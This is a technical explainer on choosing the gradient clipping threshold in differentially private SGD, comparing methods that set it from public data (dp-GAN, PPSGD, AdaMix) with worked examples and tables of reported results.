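# Using public data to set gradient clipping in differentially private learning, and when such data cannot be assumed

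## Background: how the clipping threshold sets the noise

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any single record in its input. This matters in machine learning because a model trained on hospital files or private messages can retain traces of individual records, and researchers have extracted training text and images from finished models. The most common way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of improving a model through many small corrections. DP-SGD caps each record's influence on each correction and then adds random noise.

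Whoever trains the model must choose the cap, a single number called the clipping threshold C. A poor choice reduces accuracy. The information needed to choose well is in the records that need protection, so looking it up is itself a privacy risk. One way to avoid this risk is to use information from other records that don't need protection.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

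Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In training, the output is the model. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 times at ε = 8, although these are worst cases over all datasets and all outcomes. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, puts the usual maximum in deep learning at ε = 10, compared with less than 1 for simple database statistics. The term δ allows a probability to exceed the limit set by ε by a small added amount, and the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

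Some papers define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. That guarantee is roughly twice as strong for the same ε, so values of ε from different papers are not always comparable. A "record" may mean either one training example or everything one user contributed.

Two properties of the definition matter for the choice of C. First, privacy losses accumulate. By the simplest rule, the ε's and δ's of successive computations on the same data add up, and the total allowed for a training run is the privacy budget. Second, further processing of a private output adds no privacy loss, as long as it does not use the private data again.

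### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form of DP-SGD that most later work uses. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Every record enters with the same small probability, so that the batch holds B records on average.
2. Compute the per-example gradients. The gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) on one record is a vector with one entry for each of the model's d parameters, and it points in the direction in which the error on that record grows fastest. Ordinary SGD needs only the average gradient of the batch. DP-SGD needs each one separately, which makes it slower.
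3. Clip. A gradient g longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d entries.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

Without clipping, nothing limits the length of a gradient, so a single unusual record could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. This maximum change is the sensitivity of the sum (under the replacement definition it is 2C). The noise must be proportional to the sensitivity, and the constant of proportionality, σ, is called the noise multiplier.

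Privacy depends on σ and not on C. If the noisy sum is divided by C, each record contributes a vector of length at most 1 and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, so the result no longer depends on C. Multiplying by C again reveals nothing new because C is known, so a record is no easier to detect when C = 100 than when C = 0.1. Ponomareva and colleagues list only three quantities that determine ε once δ is fixed: the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. For a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and any C, the tighter of their two accounting methods gives ε = 0.59 after one pass through the data and ε = 4.62 after a hundred. The argument also applies to thresholds that change from step to step, provided that they are not derived from the private records without privacy protection.

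Accuracy is another matter, because the model receives the noise at its full size, σC.

### Bias against noise

After the division by B, the noise in each entry of the average gradient has standard deviation σC/B. Across d independent entries, the noise vector has length about σC√d/B. For a small model with 10,000 parameters, a batch of 1,000 and σ = 1, this length is about 0.1 for C = 1 and 0.5 for C = 5. With a million parameters, it would be ten times as large. Ponomareva and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of steps, a batch K times as large cuts the noise by a factor of nearly K at the same ε, though the returns eventually diminish and larger batches require more computation.

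A smaller C reduces the noise but can bias the average gradient, as an invented example shows. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 gradients in the batch have length 0.5 and point the same way, while the other 200 have length 5 and point the opposite way. Counting the direction of the 800 as positive, the true average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.6. The table gives the average after clipping, its distance from −0.6 (the clipping bias), the length of the noise, and a typical total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise length.

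| C | Clipped average | Bias | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At C = 1 the clipped average points the wrong way, because the 200 long gradients are cut to a fifth of their length while the short ones, which outnumber them, are unchanged. At C = 2 the two groups cancel, so the step is only noise even though the model still has plenty to learn. Above C = 5 no gradients are clipped, and raising C further only adds noise.

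The noise is drawn afresh at every step and partly averages out over time, but the bias can push in the same direction repeatedly. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) summarises earlier theoretical work showing that clipping can keep SGD from ever reaching a point where the true gradient is zero. The convergence bound in *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) includes both effects. Its noise term grows with d and, through the noise that privacy requires, with C², while its bias term has C² in the denominator.

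For a single step it is possible to solve for the best C. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, minimised the expected squared error for a fixed batch. They proved that the best threshold either equals the length of one of the gradients or satisfies

C = (N · G) / (N · N + σ²d),

where G is the sum of the gradients that exceed C and N is the sum of the same gradients after each has shrunk to length 1. In the example, N has length 200 and G has length 1,000, so C = 200,000 / (40,000 + 10,000) = 4, which agrees with the table. Doubling σ brings the best threshold down to 2.5. Squared error is only a rough yardstick for training, though. Rehn and colleagues showed that reducing it improves a bound on the expected progress of one step, for smooth losses and small step sizes, and that is some distance from a statement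 about final accuracy.

C hardly matters when every gradient in the batch is longer than C. Halving C then halves both the clipped average and the noise, and doubling the learning rate (the size of the step) restores the original update exactly. Ponomareva and colleagues reproduce an image-classification experiment in which accuracy stayed the same over a wide range of thresholds as long as the product of C and the learning rate was constant, but collapsed once C exceeded the gradient lengths. This seems to favour setting C low rather than high, and many papers simply fix it at 0.1 or 1.

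A very low threshold gives every record nearly the same weight in the sum, however badly the model handles it. Hard examples tend to have long gradients, so clipping shrinks theirs the most. Rehn and colleagues measured this on SUN397, a collection of about 87,000 photographs of scenes in 397 classes of uneven size. With a small C, the hard classes lost far more of their gradient than the easy ones, and the gap widened as privacy became stricter. A larger C recovered much of the accuracy on hard classes but slightly reduced it on easy ones.

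### Why one fixed threshold is hard to choose

The right C depends on how long the gradients are, which is difficult to know in advance. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) worked with federated learning. In their method, each user's device computes one update, clips it and sends it to a server, which sums the clipped updates and adds the noise. The fixed thresholds they used for comparison ranged from 0.22 to 0.95 on one image task and from 16 to 135 on a task with posts from the Stack Overflow forum. A default of 1 would be slightly high for the image task and far too low for the Stack Overflow task.

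Gradient lengths also vary within a single run. *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (van der Veen, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) found that, in a small image network trained without privacy, they could differ greatly between the start and end of training, and also differed between layers and between the weights and biases within a layer. According to *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), gradients tend to shrink as the model improves, so a threshold that suited the early steps usually ends up clipping almost nothing, while the noise stays as large as it was at the start.

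The noise added for privacy also changes the gradient lengths. Rehn and colleagues often found that more noise called for a larger C, although the formula above implies a smaller one. For example, when they fine-tuned a small pretrained image model on SUN397, the best threshold was larger under strict privacy than under loose privacy. Their explanation is that noise slows learning, so examples that would have become easy stay hard and keep their long gradients. The formula still holds at each step, but the gradients that go into it have changed. A threshold that works at ε = 8 may therefore be a poor choice at ε = 0.5, and so may one tuned without noise, which is a common shortcut.

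Trying several values of C and keeping the best uses privacy budget for every trial on the private records. By simple addition, five runs at ε = 1 use a total of ε = 5. With better accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, or with its logarithm if the number of trials is random. One tuning algorithm that Wei and colleagues analyse has a total ε slightly above three times that of a single run, so a total budget of 3 leaves less than 1 for training the final model. Because C interacts with the learning rate, a proper search has to vary both, and trying five values of each takes 25 training runs.

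Many researchers leave the privacy loss from tuning out of the ε they report. Comparing candidate settings does leak information, because it requires repeated access to the same data, as Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Differential Privacy*. It is less clear how serious the leak is. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an attack on small classifiers of an older type that exposed outlying records through the choice of settings alone, but they consider private training of the final model a much more important safeguard than private tuning.

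To avoid the search, Abadi and colleagues suggested setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and recomputing the median at every step would let C follow the gradients as they change. But the median comes from the private records, so using it without noise puts unprotected information about them into every update, and the formal privacy guarantee no longer holds.

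### Measuring on public data

The same measurement on public data has no such problem. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) defines a dataset as public if using it in any computation adds no privacy loss. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (2024) builds this into the definition of DP by requiring the inequality to hold for every fixed public dataset and every pair of private datasets that differ in one record. The guarantee covers only the private records, so the algorithm may use the public ones without noise.

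Being downloadable therefore does not make data public in this sense. Anyone can read a medical question on an open forum, but its author may have good reason to want it protected. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that publicly available datasets can contain private information. Someone has to decide that a set of records needs no protection, and the mathematical analysis starts from that decision.

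The definition also does not require public and private data to be similar. In *Private Estimation with Public Data* (2022), they may even come from different domains. Unsuitable public data can therefore ruin a model's accuracy but not its privacy guarantee. In-distribution public data, which come from the same distribution as the private records, are best for accuracy. For example, if the private records come from a hospital's patients, the public data could come from other patients of that hospital who agreed to open use of their files. Any difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

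Such public records make it easy to set the clipping threshold C_t for step t. Before the private step, the trainer computes the current model's per-example gradients on, say, a hundred public records and derives C_t from their lengths. The trainer then clips the private gradients at C_t and adds noise with standard deviation σC_t. Setting C_t this way uses no privacy budget, because the public records need no protection and the current model is the output of earlier noisy steps, which can be processed further without additional privacy loss. It does require some extra computation at each step.

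Ponomareva and colleagues recommend using public data more broadly, by tuning all of a model's settings on a similar public dataset and using the private one only for the final run. This requires enough public records to train whole models, and the resulting threshold suits a model that learned from other data, possibly without noise. Measuring public gradient lengths on the private model at every step requires only enough records to estimate a typical length, and it lets the threshold adjust as that model's gradients grow or shrink. This method still needs a rule for turning a list of public gradient lengths into one number.

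## Thresholds based on the average public gradient

The simplest such rule takes an average. dp-GAN (2018) averages the lengths of the public gradients. PPSGD (2020) instead averages the gradients themselves and then takes the length of the result, which can be much smaller. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest.

### dp-GAN: separate bounds for groups of parameters

Zhang, Ji and Wang (2018), in *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model*, wanted to share collections of images without exposing the people behind them. They trained a generative model with DP and released it so that anyone could draw synthetic images from it. The model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Only the discriminator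 uses real data, so Zhang and colleagues clipped gradients and added noise only there. The generator learns from the discriminator's responses, and because this only processes a private output further, it adds no privacy loss.

They assumed that a small public dataset was available and took new measurements on it before every discriminator update, so that the threshold could vary between layers and over time. Each update works as follows.

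1. Draw a random batch of public images and compute the discriminator's gradient on each.
2. Give each parameter a bound equal to the average size of its gradient over that batch.
3. Cluster the parameters. Each begins as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two groups whose bounds are closest in ratio until k groups remain. Two groups with bounds a and b merge into one with bound √(a² + b²).
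4. Draw a batch of private images, compute the per-example gradients and cut each gradient into k pieces, one for each group.
5. Clip each piece to its group's bound c and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc.
6. Average the results and update the discriminator with Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

Suppose a model has four parameters with bounds of 3, 4, 0.3 and 0.4, and k = 2. The algorithm merges the first two into a group with bound 5 and the last two into a group with bound 0.5. With σ = 1, the first two parameters receive noise of size 5 and the last two receive noise of size 0.5. A single threshold for the whole gradient would be about 5.02, and noise of that size would typically be more than ten times as large as the gradients of the last two parameters.

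A separate bound for every parameter would tailor the noise even more closely, but it would use more of the privacy budget. A record can reach the bound in every group at once, so its total influence relative to the noise grows with the square root of the number of groups. The paper's formal proof does not account for this growth. Clustering parameters into groups is a compromise between these effects. Zhang and colleagues reported that grouping raised the number of training iterations the privacy budget allowed on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from 560 to 780.

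The paper is inconsistent about the group bounds. Its clustering algorithm combines the members' bounds with the square-root formula, but in the implementation it describes, each group uses the average of those bounds. For bounds of 3 and 4, the average is 3.5 and the formula gives 5, so averaging means 30% less noise and more clipping.

### What adaptive clipping added on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark dataset at random into 2% public and 98% private data, which makes 1,200 of the 60,000 MNIST training images public. Because the split is random, the public data come from the same distribution as the private data, which is much harder to arrange in practice than in an experiment. A survey of privacy in GANs, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), calls the assumption of an available public dataset too strong for private data release.

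They measured quality with the Inception score. A classifier labels the synthetic images, and the score is high if it is confident about each image and if the images cover all the classes. With ten digits the score can range from 1 to 10. Real MNIST images scored 9.96 and images from a GAN without privacy 9.05. The private runs had a stated budget of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and Zhang and colleagues switched their additions on and off:

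| Grouping | Adaptive clipping | Warm start | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 6.59 |
| Weights and biases apart | No | No | 6.46 |
| None | Yes | No | 7.76 |
| Clustering | Yes | No | 8.03 |
| Weights and biases apart | Yes | No | 8.20 |
| Weights and biases apart | Yes | Yes | 8.64 |

Adaptive clipping alone raised the score by 1.17, by far the largest single improvement in the table. Grouping helped only when combined with adaptive clipping. The elaborate clustering did slightly worse than simply separating the biases, whose gradients are often close to zero, from the weights. The best result also needed a warm start, in which the model trains on the public images without noise before private training begins. On MNIST the warm start lasted 300 iterations, which is long given that the privacy budget allowed only a few hundred private iterations.

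The benefit did not carry over to unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues trained a new discriminator to tell real images from synthetic ones and scored its success, so a lower score meant the synthetic images were harder to detect. The score was 0.31 with or without adaptive clipping, and only the run with a warm start scored lower, at 0.28.

Even the MNIST gain is hard to interpret, because it depends on how good the fixed threshold in the comparison was, and the paper's table of settings does not list one. Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020), in *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*, also checked the public code for these experiments and found that it mistakenly divides the noise by the square root of the batch size. With batches of 64, the noise was eight times too small, so the effective noise multiplier was about 0.14 instead of the stated 1.086. They also objected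 that the code clips each group of parameters separately, which the privacy analysis did not properly cover. The stated ε = 4 therefore does not apply to the scores in the table. The runs can still be compared with one another, but only at a noise level far below what the guarantee requires, and the choice of C matters most when the noise is large.

Schwabedal and colleagues then trained their own private GAN on MNIST with fixed thresholds. C = 0.1 and C = 1 gave similar scores, while C = 100 was clearly worse. The two low thresholds scored similarly because of Adam, which dp-GAN also uses. When every gradient is longer than C, changing C only rescales the whole update, and Adam cancels the rescaling even if the learning rate stays the same. A low fixed threshold would therefore have been a strong alternative to adaptive clipping.

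This argument applies to a single threshold for the whole gradient. Separate bounds also change how the noise is shared between large and small parameters, and Adam cannot undo that. Part of dp-GAN's gain may therefore come from fitting the noise to each layer rather than from updating the bounds as the gradients change. The ablation cannot separate these effects because it has no run with well-chosen, fixed separate bounds.

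### Private image generation after dp-GAN

GANobfuscator, published in 2019, used the same adaptive clipping, according to Fan's *A Survey of Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks*. In *GS-WGAN*, Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) showed that a private GAN could set its clipping threshold without public data. Their training loss penalises the discriminator when the length of its gradient with respect to the input image differs from 1. They clipped this gradient as it passed to the generator, so they could set C = 1 in advance on theoretical grounds. The loss in dp-GAN contains the same penalty, but dp-GAN clips the gradients with respect to the discriminator's parameters, and the penalty does not fix their length.

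Chen and colleagues reached an Inception score of 9.23 on MNIST at ε = 10, compared with 4.76 for a GAN they trained with ordinary DP-SGD. Their score is not directly comparable with dp-GAN's 8.64, because of the different budgets and the error in dp-GAN's noise. The result still shows that changing what the trainer clips can remove the need to search for a threshold.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since overtaken GANs in private image synthesis. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, reports that the best results come from diffusion models pretrained on public images. The benchmark *DPImageBench* (2025) found that such pretraining helped diffusion models more than GANs. Public data thus remain central to private image generation, but they are used for pretraining rather than for setting the clipping threshold.

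### PPSGD: a threshold that only falls

Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning with Small Public Data*, worked on simpler models, mostly linear classifiers with two classes. They assumed access to a few dozen public records from the same distribution as the private ones. They saw little use in adding gradients from so few records to the updates, because each record would either affect only a handful of steps or be reused so often that the model would overfit to it. Their algorithm, Private-Public Stochastic Gradient Descent (PPSGD), instead uses the public records to control the noise.

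After every private step, PPSGD computes the average gradient ḡ over all public records at the new model, without clipping, and compares its length with the current threshold:

- if ϕ‖ḡ‖ < C_t, then C_{t+1} = (1 − β)C_t;
- otherwise C_{t+1} = C_t.

The trainer chooses the multiplier ϕ and the rate β in advance. For example, if β = 0.3, ϕ = 5 and the public gradient's length stays at 0.1, then ϕ‖ḡ‖ = 0.5. A threshold C that starts at 1 falls to 0.7 and then to 0.49, where it stays because 0.5 is no longer less than C. If the gradient's length later shrinks to 0.05, ϕ‖ḡ‖ drops to 0.25, and two more cuts bring C down to about 0.24.

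If the public gradient grows to 0.4 instead, C stays the same, because the rule never raises it. A threshold therefore stays too low if it starts too low or if it falls because the public gradients happened to cancel for a few steps. Wang and Zhou designed the rule for losses whose gradients shrink as the model learns. It is riskier when gradients grow during training, or when noise keeps hard examples from becoming easy, as Rehn and colleagues observed.

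PPSGD uses a similar rule to set the privacy budget for the next step. Its noise vector has a typical length of (C/B)√(2d/ρ), where ρ is the budget that the step uses on its batch. If this length exceeds a chosen multiple of ‖ḡ‖ (ten in the experiments), the next step's budget grows by a factor of 1 + α. The rationale is that a step dominated by noise is close to a random walk, so it is better to take fewer steps with less noise. With α = 0.3, each increase shortens the noise by about 12%. For example, if the noise has length 1.2 and the public gradient has length 0.1, the noise exceeds the limit of 1. The first increase reduces the noise to about 1.05, and the second reduces it to 0.92, which is below the limit, so the budget stops growing. Each step then uses 1.69 times as much budget as before.

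The total privacy budget is fixed, so using more of it on each step leaves enough for fewer steps. Lowering the clipping threshold C, by contrast, reduces the noise without using more of the budget.

When PPSGD has used up the privacy budget, it fine-tunes the model on the public records alone, so this stage needs no noise. It minimises the average public loss plus λ times the squared distance from the privately trained model. The penalty limits how far the model moves to fit a few dozen records.

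### Results on eight datasets

Wang and Zhou tested PPSGD on six classification and two regression datasets, averaging results over 20 runs. They used 80% of each dataset for training and treated 0.1% of the training data as public, or 0.01% for the two largest datasets. Every public set had fewer than 50 records. These percentages give about 26 public records for Adult, a census dataset with 123 features.

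The main private baseline was Agd, a gradient descent method that also adapts its privacy budget from step to step but must spend some of that budget on the information it uses. Agd received the public records as extra private data. The table shows four of the comparisons. "Agd + public" averages Agd's model with one trained only on the public records. The first three rows give accuracy (higher is better), and the last gives squared error (lower is better) on cadata, a set of California house prices.

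| Dataset and loss | ε | PPSGD | Agd | Agd + public | Public only | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, hinge | 0.1 | 0.7882 | 0.7863 | 0.7872 | 0.7441 | 0.8401 |
| Adult, squared | 0.1 | 0.7941 | 0.7689 | 0.7729 | 0.7706 | 0.8412 |
| MiniBooNE, hinge | 0.5 | 0.8045 | 0.7151 | 0.7366 | 0.6950 | 0.8252 |
| cadata, squared | 0.3 | 0.1027 | 0.1461 | 0.1253 | 0.3327 | 0.0948 |

PPSGD did better than Agd in 26 of 28 comparisons across all datasets, losses and privacy budgets. On cadata, it closed most of the gap between Agd and training without privacy. On Adult with hinge loss at ε = 0.1, the two performed nearly the same, and neither did much better than always predicting the more common class, which would be right about 76% of the time.

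With hinge loss, the threshold C probably accounts for very little of this. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), where x is the record, y its label (+1 or −1) and w the model. Its gradient is −yx for any record that the model gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than 1, and zero for all others. Wang and Zhou scaled every record to length 1, so each gradient has length 1 or 0 throughout training. Since the individual gradients don't shrink gradually, C has no such change to follow, and any C below 1 only acts as a smaller learning rate.

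They also set ϕ = 100 for hinge loss. With this setting, a threshold that starts at C = 1 falls only if the average public gradient has a norm below 0.01, which will seldom happen with a few dozen records. In their tests on synthetic data, ϕ hardly affected accuracy with this loss.

Squared loss differs because its gradient has length 2|wᵀx − y| for a record of length 1, so it shrinks along with the prediction error. In the same synthetic tests, a moderate ϕ of about 5 improved accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that the threshold rule is useful, but it comes from one artificial problem.

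The results on real data do not isolate the effect of the threshold rule, because every PPSGD score also reflects the adaptive budget and the final fine-tuning. Other figures suggest that these matter considerably. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, PPSGD beat Agd by nearly nine percentage points with hinge loss, where the threshold rule has almost no effect. On cadata, averaging Agd with a public-only model closed almost half the gap between Agd and PPSGD, even though the public-only model was three times worse than PPSGD. If such a simple use of the public records helps that much, fine-tuning on them could account for a large part of PPSGD's advantage. A run with fine-tuning but a fixed threshold would have settled this, but Wang and Zhou report none on the real datasets.

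### The length of an average and the average length

PPSGD's rule can also set the threshold far below the length of the gradients being clipped, a weakness that its experiments were unlikely to reveal. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately, but PPSGD sets the threshold from the length of the average public gradient, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, the gradients (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4) each have length 5, but their average is (0.5, 0), which has length 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would cut each gradient to a tenth of its length.

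This would do little harm here, because all four gradients shrink equally and their average keeps its direction, but when the lengths differ, the direction can change. In the earlier example of 800 gradients of length 0.5 pointing one way and 200 of length 5 pointing the other, the true average was −0.6. Setting C to the length of that average, 0.6, gives a clipped average of +0.28, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Multiplying by ϕ = 5 gives C = 3 and a clipped average of −0.2, which at least has the right sign. dp-GAN uses the average of the lengths, which cannot cancel, but the sign is still wrong in this example. The many short gradients keep the average length far below that of the 200 long ones, giving C = 1.4 and a clipped average of +0.12.

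Cancellation is common in practice. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) compared the gradients of single records with their batch average. Long gradients tended to point roughly the same way as the average, while short ones were almost at right angles to it or pointed against it.

The amount of cancellation also depends on how many records go into the average. For n independent records, the expected squared length of the average gradient is

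‖μ‖² + V/n,

where μ is the true mean gradient and V is the variance of the per-example gradients, summed over all parameters. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) uses this standard decomposition to analyse ordinary training. When the model is close to its optimum, μ is close to zero and only V/n remains, so the average of n gradients is about √n times shorter than a typical single gradient.

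The right ϕ for PPSGD therefore depends on the size of the public set. With 26 public records, the average gradient near the optimum is about a fifth as long as a typical gradient, so ϕ = 5 makes ϕ‖ḡ‖ almost exactly the typical length. With 2,600 public records and the same ϕ, ϕ‖ḡ‖ would be a tenth of the typical length, and C would keep falling until nearly every gradient was clipped. More public data would make the threshold worse unless the trainer also raised ϕ. Wang and Zhou found that the same settings worked across many problems, but they tested only tiny public sets.

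*Differentially Private Deep Learning with ModelMix* (2022) gives an example with three records in which the size of the average gradient is a poor basis for choosing the clipping threshold C. At the model's optimum, the three gradients average to zero because two point one way and the third, which is as long as the other two together, points the other way. Clipping at C = 1 makes all three equally long, so their average becomes 1/3 and the model moves away from the optimum even without noise. The paper concludes that C should be sufficiently larger than the spread of the individual gradients, however small their average.

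*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) observes that DP-SGD often works well with a small threshold C. It also constructs a failure similar to the one above, in which the clipped gradients cancel over a whole range of models and training stalls.

Wang and Zhou noted that the gradient of a single record need not shrink as the model learns, and that the length of the longest public gradient would be a more reasonable basis for C than the average if the public set contained no outliers. They kept the average because they had drawn their public records at random, and a single outlier could have determined a threshold based on the longest gradient.

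## Thresholds set at a percentile of public gradient lengths

Setting the threshold C at a percentile of the public gradient lengths avoids the problems of using the average gradient or the longest one. Lengths cannot cancel as gradients can when averaged, and a single outlier hardly changes a percentile. For example, if C is the 45th smallest of 50 lengths, it stays the same even if the longest becomes a hundred times longer.

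Andrew and colleagues had already used quantile clipping in federated learning, but they measured the quantile on private updates, which used some of the privacy budget. *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2022) measures it on public images instead, which uses none of the budget. Its method, AdaMix, is for image classification with a few labelled public images of every class and a larger private collection.

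### AdaMix step by step

AdaMix passes each image through ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the public ImageNet collection, and trains only a linear classifier on the 2,048 features that the network outputs. For MIT-67, a set of photographs of indoor scenes in 67 classes, the classifier has about 137,000 parameters, while the full network has more than 20 million.

1. Warm start: train the classifier on the public images alone, without noise, until it converges.
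2. Compute the current classifier's gradient on each public image and set C_t to the 90th percentile of the lengths.
3. Compute the gradient on every private image and clip it at C_t.
4. Add up the public gradients to get a matrix with one row per feature and one column per class. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the directions in feature space along which it is largest. Project each clipped private gradient onto the top P of these directions.
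5. Sum the projected gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC_t to each entry.
6. Convert the result back to the original features, add the sum of the public gradients (neither clipped nor noisy) and a small term that pulls the weights towards zero, and update the classifier.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the privacy budget runs out. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the sensitivity is still at most C_t. The public gradients enter the update at full length, so C_t also affects how much the private images count relative to the public ones.

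Golatkar and colleagues use all the private images in every step, instead of a random batch, and set a high σ of 20. MIT-67 has about 5,000 private images, so the clipped gradients sum to a vector of length at most 5,000 · C_t. The noise has length about 20 · C_t · √137,000, or 7,400 · C_t. A single step is therefore mostly noise, and the model learns only because the noise partly averages out over many steps. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard accounting for Gaussian noise allows about 28 steps at ε = 1 and about 200 at ε = 3. A smaller σ would allow fewer steps at the same ε, and accuracy was better with more noise and more steps.

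### Why the average gradient would not work here

Golatkar and colleagues rejected PPSGD's rule because the length of an average gradient may be a poor guide to the lengths of individual ones. The warm start makes this mismatch worse, because once the classifier has converged on the public images, their average gradient is close to zero, however long the individual gradients are. PPSGD's rule would then start reducing C at the first private step and might keep doing so throughout training. PPSGD itself largely avoids this problem because it trains on the public records only at the end.

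In AdaMix, the length of a single gradient has a simple meaning. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, it is

‖x‖ · ‖p − y‖,

where x is the image's feature vector, p is the list of predicted class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. AdaMix normalises the features, which puts an upper limit on the gradients. If ‖x‖ = 1, a completely confident mistake gives the greatest possible length, √2 or about 1.41. An image whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a length between 0.10 and 0.14.

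A fixed threshold of 1.41 would therefore never clip anything, and the trainer could choose it without looking at any data. The trainer uses the percentile to reduce the noise below that level. If 90% of the gradients are shorter than 0.7, setting C_t = 0.7 halves the noise and shortens only the gradients of the images that the model gets most wrong. As the predictions improve, the threshold falls further.

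### Results on six image datasets

Golatkar and colleagues tested AdaMix on photographs of flowers, birds (CUB-200), dogs, pets, indoor scenes (MIT-67) and general objects (Caltech-256). They made two or five training images per class public and kept the rest private, so the public and private data came from the same distribution. In the table of test errors below, "fully private" training treats every image as private and starts from zero, while "public only" training does not use the private images. The PPSGD variant, like AdaMix, uses all private images at each step. Golatkar and colleagues tuned its settings by hand.

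| Dataset | Public only | Fully private, ε = 3 | PPSGD variant, ε = 3 | AdaMix, ε = 3 | AdaMix, ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 40.16% | 81.42% | 39.22% | 36.11% | 39.48% | 12.34% |
| CUB-200 | 64.01% | 81.61% | 61.59% | 59.15% | 63.58% | 31.97% |
| Stanford Dogs | 16.58% | 15.93% | 15.61% | 12.72% | 15.38% | 10.08% |
| MIT-67 | 43.58% | 42.99% | 39.60% | 33.03% | 40.46% | 25.17% |
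| Oxford Pets | 12.83% | 12.37% | 11.15% | 9.53% | 11.54% | 7.17% |
| Caltech-256 | 24.88% | 27.15% | 23.71% | 20.85% | 23.74% | 14.64% |

On MIT-67 at ε = 3, AdaMix closed 57% of the gap between training on the public images alone and training on all the images without privacy. On the dog and pet datasets, it closed nearly 60%. Averaged over the six datasets, its error was 68% higher than that of non-private training, while the error of fully private training was 167% higher.

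Private training should beat the public-only model, which protects the private images perfectly because it never uses them. At ε = 1, the public-only model did better than fully private training on all six datasets, with a gap of 55 percentage points on Oxford Flowers. In Golatkar and colleagues' results at ε = 3, fully private training was slightly ahead on MIT-67, Stanford Dogs and Oxford Pets, although they write that the public-only model always does better. They estimate that fully private training can need ten times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

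At ε = 1, AdaMix hardly improved on public-only training for two of the datasets. It reduced error on Oxford Flowers from 40.16% to 39.48%, closing about 2% of the gap, and closed about 1% on CUB-200. These results are averages over three runs with no published measure of spread, so such small differences are weak evidence of improvement. Someone with a budget of ε = 1 and similar data might reasonably choose not to use the private images. One likely reason for the small gain is that 28 noisy steps are too few when each class has few private images. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per class, compared with 80 in MIT-67.

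The gain also depends on the number of public images. It was largest when they were scarce and disappeared when there were as many public images as private ones.

### What clipping contributed

The comparison with the PPSGD variant does not isolate the effect of the percentile rule, because the two methods also train on the public images at different stages. Golatkar and colleagues found PPSGD's training order ineffective for image models.

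Their ablation is more informative. The warm start reduced the error most. Adding adaptive clipping to a version with a warm start and fixed settings reduced it further, and by more than adding projection did. As with dp-GAN, the size of this gain depends on how good the fixed threshold was, and the paper does not give that threshold.

A plausible reason for the small effect of projection is that it removed few directions. Golatkar and colleagues kept 2,000 directions in these experiments, and ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features. If the 2,000 are directions in feature space, as they are in the algorithm, projection shortened the noise vector by only about 1%.

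A warm start is possible without public images. Golatkar and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model that represents images and their descriptions in the same space, and set the classifier's initial weights from the class names alone. On MIT-67 at ε = 3, this worked better than starting from zero but worse than starting from a few public images. Class names provide no image gradients, so the trainer would still need another way to set C_t.

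### Which percentile to use

Golatkar and colleagues used the 90th percentile throughout, but when they varied it, the 75th did better on CUB-200 and Caltech-256. The 90th still beat all the baselines on both.

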